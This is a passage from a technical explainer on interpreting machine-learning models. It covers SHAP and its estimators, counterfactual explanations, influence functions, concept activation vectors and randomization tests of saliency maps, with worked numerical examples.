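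LIME's explanations also vary because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this by running LIME 100 times on the same prediction of a 500-tree random forest, using 1,000 samples and listing the top five features each time. Only three features made the list consistently, and their order varied. This was only one test point, but it shows that the explanation from a single run of LIME may depend partly on chance.

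Widening the kernel reduces the noise. In the *OptiLIME* (2020) experiments, it made explanations more repeatable but worsened the surrogate's fit to the model. The right width depends on how sharply the model's output curves near the input, which users generally do not know, as *Green LIME* (2025) points out, so the choice remains unsettled. Using more samples also helps but takes more computing time. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many variants meant to repair LIME and warns that LIME's problems are connected, so easing one may worsen another.

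### The SHAP framework

In LIME, the kernel, the loss and the penalty on complexity are all choices made by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked whether a few reasonable requirements could settle them. They began by defining a class of methods. An additive feature attribution method explains a prediction with a surrogate of the form

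g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where M is the number of features, each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the feature's score. They showed that six existing methods fit this definition:

- LIME fits a surrogate of exactly this kind.
- DeepLIFT scores fit if "absent" means that a feature takes its reference value.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every unit's reference value set to zero.
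- Shapley regression values come from retraining a linear model on every subset of the features and comparing the predictions.
- Shapley sampling values avoid the retraining. They approximate the removal of a feature by averaging over values from the training data.
- Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework, includes a nearly identical sampling method.

Lundberg and Lee then set three requirements. Local accuracy, their name for completeness, requires the scores plus φ₀ to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the original input to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall from one model to another if the feature adds at least as much to the output in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present. For example, if the term 2x₁ in the two-input model became 3x₁, the score of x₁ could not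 fall.

Their central theorem is that only one set of scores in this class satisfies all three requirements. These are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The proof draws on a 1985 result by Peyton Young. Any additive method that gives other scores therefore violates local accuracy or consistency.

Features play the part of players here, and a coalition is a set of features that are present together. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

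φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula is therefore an average over orders.

In the two-input model, the coalition values are 0 for no features, 2 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 6 for both. If x₁ joins first, it adds 2 and then x₂ adds 4. If x₂ joins first, it adds 0 and then x₁ adds 6. The averages are

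φ₁ = (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and φ₂ = (4 + 0)/2 = 2

The Shapley values are 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to 6, as local accuracy requires. Each input gets half of the joint term, and x₁ also gets the 2 that it produces on its own. Integrated Gradients gives the same values here, but the two methods disagree in the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, where the Shapley values were ½ each.

The theorem gives a single answer only once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose the baseline for x₂ were 1 instead of 0. The coalition values would become 0, 6, 0 and 6, and the Shapley values would become 6 and 0. These Shapley values and the earlier ones both satisfy all three requirements. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output given the known values of the features in S, and they call the resulting scores SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations). φ₀ is then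 the model's average output when no feature is known, and the scores add up to the difference between φ₀ and the prediction.

That average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer two optional simplifications. One assumes that the features are independent, so the software can fill in absent features without regard to the present ones, though researchers disagree about whether it should do this when features are correlated. The other assumes that the model is linear, so the software can insert the average value of each absent feature and run the model once. If the model isn't linear, the result can be wrong. For example, if a feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the model squares it, the average output is 2, but the output at the average value is 1.

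### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's second theorem links the Shapley formula to LIME. LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the penalty on complexity is zero, the loss is squared error, and the weight of a mask with |z′| features present is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of masks with that many features present. Estimating SHAP values with this regression is called Kernel SHAP.

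The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. In the two-input model this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 6. Each of the other two masks has weight 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = ½, so what remains is to minimise

½(2 − φ₁)² + ½(0 − φ₂)²

Substituting φ₂ = 6 − φ₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives 2φ₁ = 8, so φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 2, as before.

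Unlike LIME's kernel, SHAP's does not favour masks close to the original input. With ten features, a mask that keeps nine and a mask that keeps one each have a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full masks matter most because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone and when almost all the others are present. The inputs that determine SHAP's scores can therefore be very unlike the input whose prediction it explains.

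Kernel SHAP is exact only if it uses every possible mask. In practice it samples masks, so its estimates have random error. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Kernel SHAP by default fills in absent features from a fixed reference, and so assumes that features are independent. The regression is older than SHAP. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) credit the theorem behind it to 1988 work in econometrics by Charnes and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across an equivalent result there while preparing their paper.

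### Deep SHAP and Tree SHAP

Kernel SHAP can explain any model, but it has to run the model many times. Other versions of SHAP are faster because they use the internal structure of a particular kind of model.

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). Integrated Gradients gives the same result when the baseline is the average input.

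Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT by replacing its hand-made rules with the SHAP values of each small component of the network. Lundberg and Lee divide the SHAP value of each input to a component by that input's difference from its average, then multiply these ratios back through the layers. The method is fast because simple formulas give the SHAP values for linear units, activation functions with one input, and units that output the maximum of their inputs.

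The result for the whole network is an approximation. It relies on both assumptions, independent features and a linear model, and correct scores for every component do not guarantee correct scores for the combination. A single ReLU is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the coalition values are 0 for neither input, 0 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and 2 for both, so the exact Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 1½ for x₂. Deep SHAP first splits the change in the ReLU's input, which rises from −1 to 2, into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. It then multiplies both by the ReLU's ratio of output change to input change, 2/3, and gets 2/3 and 4/3. These add up to the correct total of 2 but differ from the Shapley values. Deep SHAP sets the proportions before the ReLU, so the split doesn't reflect the fact that x₂ can activate the unit by itself and x₁ cannot.

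Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published after the 2017 paper, covers models made of decision trees. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, describe it as fast and exact. Trees allow this because an input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the way there. The leaf's contribution is therefore a product with one factor per feature, and the Shapley values of a product can be computed without going through all the coalitions. "Exact" refers only to the arithmetic, since the user still has to choose how to treat absent features.

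### The original experiments

In one of three tests of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee measured its efficiency by explaining one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated every estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP estimated the true values more accurately than Shapley sampling, with fewer runs of the model, and LIME's scores could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

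Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with the judgement of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise, and asked how much each symptom contributed to a score of 2. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when it comes first and the 3 it takes away when it comes second. Another 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Together the men earned $5, which was $1 for each question the best scorer got right. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer in each group as the human explanation and found that SHAP agreed with it much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT did.

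NIPS (2017) accepted the SHAP paper and published the referees' reports, in which one referee called the claim of superiority contentious and thought the two cases were chosen to favour SHAP. As a counterexample, the referee described a ReLU unit that detects a pattern in an image and outputs zero when the pattern is absent. A person might say that no pixel mattered, whereas SHAP may give positive scores to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the others. The referee also found that the algorithm for maximum units mistakenly gave a score of 3 to an input that could never affect the output. After the paper was revised, the referee recorded that these concerns had been addressed.

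The participants knew the complete rule behind each output, which people judging an explanation usually do not. But dividing $5 among three men is close to the problem Shapley values were invented for, and people may well have answered according to what seemed fair. The study is weak evidence about how to explain a deep network, because its examples had only two or three inputs and a rule that fits in a sentence.

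The third test did use a deep network, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. Each method scored the pixels of an image of an 8 by how much they favoured "8" over "3". Lundberg and Lee then erased the 20% of pixels whose removal should, by those scores, do most to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured how far the odds shifted. They compared Kernel SHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT and a newer DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and LIME worked with single pixels instead of superpixels to make the comparison fairer. Over 20 random images, the methods closer to Shapley values did better.

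This test supports SHAP more directly than the user studies do, because it checks the scores against the network's behaviour. But it is small, using only one pair of digits. The methods also explained different quantities. The two versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the network's last linear layer, while SHAP and LIME explained its final output.

### The cost of exact values and the newer estimators

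A model with M features has 2ᴹ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 101. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. Each coalition can also take many runs of the model if the software averages over several fill-in values for the absent features. Most SHAP scores for neural networks are therefore estimates, and much of the research since 2017 has been on getting better estimates from the same number of runs.

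A common improvement is paired sampling, in which every sampled coalition comes with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the values of complementary coalitions. In the two-input model, "both" and "neither" differ by 6 − 0 = 6, and "x₁ alone" and "x₂ alone" differ by 2 − 0 = 2. Those two differences are enough:

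φ₁ = (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and φ₂ = (6 − 2)/2 = 2

Adding 100 to the values of both single-feature coalitions would not change either score. Part of what an estimator learns when it is fitted to the whole function therefore has no effect on the scores.

OddSHAP, an estimator from Fumagalli and colleagues, learns only the part of the model's behavior that affects the Shapley values. It samples complementary pairs of coalitions, fits a set of decision trees to the results to find the strongest interactions between features, and then runs a regression on those interactions and the single features. The researchers compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, with 30 predictions per task and about 100 coalitions per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, compared with 2.62 for Regression MSR, which fits trees and then corrects for their errors, and 3.25 for Leverage SHAP, an improved Kernel SHAP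 that chooses its coalitions more carefully. On a crime dataset with 101 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for sampling random joining orders.

The ranking is less clear for deep networks, which were used in only two of the eight tasks. One was a language model given 14 word pieces, and the other was a vision transformer given an image cut into 16 squares. Regression MSR had slightly lower errors than OddSHAP on both. Another estimator, which assumes that five or more features never interact as a group, did very well on most of the tree models but badly on the two networks. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among that many features are mostly negligible in trees but not in deep networks, so a good result on trees may not hold for deep networks.

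Tests on neural networks used to be limited to small cases because nobody could compute exact SHAP values for larger ones. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a method that computes them on datasets where this was previously infeasible, using the average input as the baseline. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than Kernel SHAP. Tree MSR, a tree-based estimator from the same 2025 work as Regression MSR, varied widely in accuracy between datasets.

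The most accurate recent estimator, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), chooses its coalitions as it runs. It uses a statistical model to track how uncertain each Shapley value still is, and always picks the complementary pair of coalitions expected to reduce that uncertainty most. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features, including vision and language models, against six other estimators, including Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP. Averaged over the 14 tasks that allowed the full range of budgets, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and sometimes needed about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on some tasks with 20 features or fewer, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

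ShapleyOG can take up to a quarter of an hour to choose 8,192 coalitions on the larger tasks, so OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when one evaluation of the model takes a hundredth of a second. ShapleyOG is the better choice when an evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more. Rundel and colleagues give a tenth of a second as the typical time for one forward pass.

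## What do counterfactuals, training examples and concepts explain instead?

A feature attribution for a refused loan might give income a large negative score. Other methods address what this score leaves out. Counterfactual explanations show how much more income would have been needed for approval, influence functions are used to look for the past customers the model learned this use of income from, and concept methods test whether the model relied on an idea, such as job security, that has no column of its own in the data.

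### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of telling a rejected applicant that they earn £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A lender can say this without revealing how the model works, and anyone who can query the model can check it by running the changed application. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change next time.

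The method searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but gets the desired output y′:

minimise over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d measures distance and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The software holds the model's weights fixed, adjusts x′ in small steps, and raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

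d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between one person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Adding up absolute differences also tends to favour changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least £25,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 is £15,000 short. They could earn £15,000 more or owe £7,500 less. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, both changes have a distance of 1.5. Earning £5,000 more and owing £5,000 less has the same distance and would also work, as would endless other combinations. If the MAD for debt were £4,000 instead, earning £15,000 more would be the only nearest counterfactual,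 even though the lender's rule had not changed.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the search assigned values such as −0.3 to race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1. Restricting race to those two values still left some students with impossible grade averages, such as −1.6. The MAD-weighted distance removed that problem, and the explanations changed only the exam score and, for the black students, race.

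A counterfactual that changes a student's race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In this experiment, none of the explanations for white students included race, although the same network had produced their predictions.

The method's main weakness is that the nearest counterfactual may be impossible to reach. The method holds every unmentioned feature constant, but in life, changing one feature can change others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job also goes back to zero years with their employer, and if the model counts those years, the new application may fail too. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, the software reported what one woman's score would be with a glucose level of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5, as though she could set each separately.

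Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat features as independent. They argue that a person checking their records for mistakes doesn't need a causal model, since one entry can be wrong while the others are right, and that an accurate causal model would be hard to build and harder to explain to the public. This argument is reasonable for someone contesting a decision, but it gives little support to advice about what to do next. Such advice also holds only while the lender keeps the same model.

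Because a decision can have many counterfactuals, one recommendation is to give people several different ones, which the software can find by starting its search from different random points. A loan applicant who cannot raise their income may be able to pay off a debt. But the lender will usually choose which counterfactuals to show.

Images are harder. Searching for the nearest image that gets a different label is also how researchers make adversarial examples, images with changes that people can barely see but that fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these images lie just outside the space of real ones, which makes them off-manifold inputs, artificial inputs unlike anything in the data. They conclude that counterfactuals are not yet a reliable explanation for such data. (Counterfactuals about an agent's actions bring a further difficulty, because one changed action can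 alter everything that follows.)

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, consider changes to the training data instead of the input. They estimate how a prediction would differ if the model had never seen a particular training example. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so they use influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s.

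Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n training examples, and L(z, θ) the loss, or error, on example z. If z gets a small extra weight ε in the average, the best weights move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss for every pair of weights. It records how sharply the loss curves, and therefore how strongly the other examples resist a change. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Combining this with the gradient for a test case gives

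change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive result means the example helped, because the test loss would rise without it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign convention, so a positive score there means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

For example, a model with a single weight θ might predict θ for everybody, with loss (θ − y)²/2. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives θ = 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training value 6, and 3 − 1 = 2 for a test case with the value 1. The formula gives (1/3) × 2 × (−3) = −2, so removing the 6 should lower the test loss by 2. Retraining without the 6 moves θ to 1.5 and lowers the test loss from 2 to 0.125, a drop of 1.875.

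For a network with 25 million weights, the Hessian would have more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient for each test case. Each step of the approximation takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then combine the result with the gradient of every training example.

In one demonstration, they removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict readmission misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.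 The model was a logistic regression, which is simple and meets the assumptions of the theory.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally violate the first assumption and often the second. Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential examples in a convolutional network. But the network had only 2,616 weights, and Koh and Liang retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

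Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tried larger networks. For each test image they took the 40 training examples with the most estimated influence, retrained without each one, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are their results for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

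| Network | Digits, test image with highest loss | Digits, test image with median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The networks lower in the table are mostly deeper, and the estimates for them are mostly worse. Each figure comes from one test image, so the exact values matter less than the trend. Training settings also affect the quality of the estimates. In a tiny flower-classification network, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

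On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues chose. But they doubt that retraining is a usable check at this scale, because removing one photograph in 1.2 million hardly changes the network. When they continued training on all the photographs for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The effect of a little extra training may therefore hide the effect of the missing photograph. They suggest testing the influence of groups of examples instead, though Koh and Liang had left open how to estimate the effect of such large changes.

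Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that most of the mismatch arises because the formula and retraining measure different things. Retraining usually starts from random weights and may settle on a different solution, whereas the formula describes small moves away from the trained weights. Practical versions also add a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, which amounts to penalizing large moves from those weights. And if the original training stopped early, retraining changes the network partly by training it for longer. In the networks they studied, these differences explained most of the gap, and the errors from the linear approximation and inexact Hessian inversion were usually at least ten times smaller.

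(Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the existing weights gave similar results, so the importance of the starting point may vary between networks.)

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions give a good estimate of how the trained network would change if one example were removed while the network's predictions stayed as close as possible to the current ones. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. It is suitable for finding mislabelled examples, one of the original uses of influence functions. When Koh and Liang gave 10% of the emails in a spam dataset the wrong label, checking the most influential emails first repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss. But a good estimate of this response does not show whether a model retrained without a person's data would have made the same decision.

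One way to trace a prediction to training data with less computation is to save copies of the model during training and follow how the loss on the test case changed between them. Basu and colleagues accept that this works well for interpreting deep networks but note that it does not estimate what removing an example would do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a recent language model with tracing built in. It was trained on 1.2 trillion word pieces and can attribute a passage it has generated to training data as well as to parts of the input. Because its developers designed it for this purpose, it is not evidence that influence estimates are accurate for ordinary language models of that size.

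### Concept methods

A saliency map of a zebra may highlight the whole animal without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the shape or the mane. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets an analyst test directly whether the network responded to stripes.

The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations, or outputs, of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side. For a zebra photograph x, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

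S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h computes the zebra score from them. This is a derivative, like those behind saliency maps, but taken along v instead of with respect to a pixel. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. It therefore describes the class as a whole, not a single prediction.

If a layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8), a zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which counts towards the score. Another with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2, which doesn't count. The TCAV score for these two photographs is ½. Only the sign of the sensitivity matters, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra scores 1.

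Any set of photographs, even a random one, gives a vector. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a well-known network. A concept that passes has stable results across random comparison sets, but its vector may still not stand for what the analyst called it.

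Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a case where the right answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, both the test and the scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

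Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV because the participants saw only four photographs at a time, while TCAV used the whole class and received the two candidate concepts as separate sets of examples.

TCAV helped to explain a known error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and its score for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

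TCAV's main weakness is that its results depend on the chosen examples. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore suits. A high score for "CEO" could therefore reflect clothing. Changing the comparison images changes the vector too. To separate stripes from dots and mesh, the analyst has to use pictures of dots and mesh instead of random photographs. Results also vary by layer.

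*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a classifier trained on a model's activations can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. TCAV also measures a concept's effect on the class score, but it does this with a gradient, so it has the same saturation problem as plain saliency maps.

Later methods find the concepts automatically. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) reviews several of them. ACE, from 2019, cuts images into superpixels and runs the pieces through the network. It makes the cuts without regard to how the network itself divides up an image, and the isolated pieces are probably off-manifold inputs for a network trained on whole scenes. CRAFT and ICACE instead break the activations down mathematically into recurring parts. Boubekki and Clemmensen object that these methods trace the signal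 for only one class at a time, which leaves some of the image unexplained.

Boubekki and Clemmensen's method groups similar activations into clusters and labels each region of an image with its nearest cluster. A person interprets a cluster by looking at the training images closest to it. To test how much of the network's learned information the clusters capture, Boubekki and Clemmensen classified images using the clusters alone. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the original network was right on 79.1% of test images, and clusters from its last block of layers reached 75.2%. Adding earlier blocks gave more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%, so the more detailed explanation misses much of the information the network needs to tell the birds apart. Sparse autoencoders are a related attempt to find concepts automatically, mostly in language models.

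## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

An edge detector is an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no neural network or training data, so its output cannot explain why a network labelled a photograph as it did. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its outlines closely resemble some saliency maps. The outlines can fall on the parts of the object that seem relevant to the label, and a viewer who expects the network to use those parts may take the picture as confirmation that it does.

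Looking at a saliency map is a poor way to tell whether it depends on the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomization tests that remove what a network has learned and check whether the map changes.

### The weight test and the label test

The weight test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. The main network tested was Inception v3, an image classifier whose top five answers include the right category for 93.9% of test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, working from the output back to the pixels, and recomputed the maps at each of the 17 steps. In separate runs, they randomized a single layer and left the others as trained, to see which layers a map depended on. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST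 dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Because these labels are unrelated to the pictures, a network can only reach that accuracy by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The test compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map stayed the same after training on those diagnoses, it would not explain anything about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

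They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Signed rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders.
- Unsigned rank correlation does the same after dropping the minus signs.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, the spread and the pattern of the scores in each patch.
- The HOG measure records which way the edges run in each part of a map, then correlates these records.

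A baseline comparison between the gradient maps of 50 photographs and random noise gave averages within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a clearly positive value means that two maps resemble each other.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both produced different maps when the weights changed. Their maps also changed in the label test, where Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing, but Grad-CAM's result depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps of photographs stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed.

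The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in the weight test, however many blocks were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones. Its maps changed somewhat in the label test, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had been trained only on shuffled labels.

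For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the measures gave conflicting results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, and SSIM, the HOG measure and the unsigned rank correlation all still indicated similarity to the original map. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The attribution scores had therefore changed a great deal, but mostly in ways a person looking at the map would miss. The digits also stayed visible in the label test, and Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

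Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in a 2018 note. They found that the method passes the weight test if the maps keep their signs, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). This agrees with the original figures. The method's scores do depend on the weights, but a person looking at an unsigned heat map would have trouble telling that the network had been scrambled.

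### Why the image shows through

Both methods multiply a gradient term by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images that are mostly zeros.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can make the saliency maps of two unrelated networks strongly correlated. Suppose half the pixels of an image are black (0) and half are white (1), and each network has random gradients that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Both maps are then zero on every black pixel and nonzero on every white one. The rank correlation between them is about 0.86 if the signs are ignored and 0 if they are kept.

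The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients on a linear model is (x − x′) · w/2, but it should be (x − x′) · w. The factor of one half comes from an extra α inside the integral, and it violates completeness. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the output changes by 6, but the paper's formula gives an attribution of 3. The error does not affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the heat map looking the same.

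Edges can also appear in a map without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

Σ a · w

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions that include the pixel, w is the filter weight that falls on the pixel, and a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In an area of uniform brightness, the nearby ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. It can change only where the brightness changes.

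A saliency map can mark an edge even when the filter is untrained. For example, an arbitrary filter (2, −3, 2) can be applied to a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. At the first bright pixel the filter gives 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3, so the ReLU there is inactive, while all the others are active. The gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 in the flat areas, but −1, 4 and −1 at the three pixels around the inactive ReLU, where the edge is. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

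They also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as those for the full photograph. Such maps may still carry information about the network's architecture, since sliding small filters over an image is a design choice. But they can explain a prediction only if knowing the architecture is enough to explain it.

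### Proofs for methods that alter the backward pass

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a mathematical reason for guided backpropagation's failure. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

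This happens because, at each ReLU, the method lets a filter contribute to the map of a patch only if the filter responded to that patch and the signal coming back from the class score is positive. The map is therefore an average of the random filters that responded. For example, a filter responds to a two-pixel patch with values (1, 0) if its first weight is positive. Among the filters that respond, the second weight is negative as often as it is positive, so it averages zero. The average filter is therefore a multiple of the patch.

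Changing the class changes which filters have a positive signal, but the new set is also a random selection, so the average stays about the same. The plain gradient also uses the negative signals, which roughly cancel the positive ones and leave noise.

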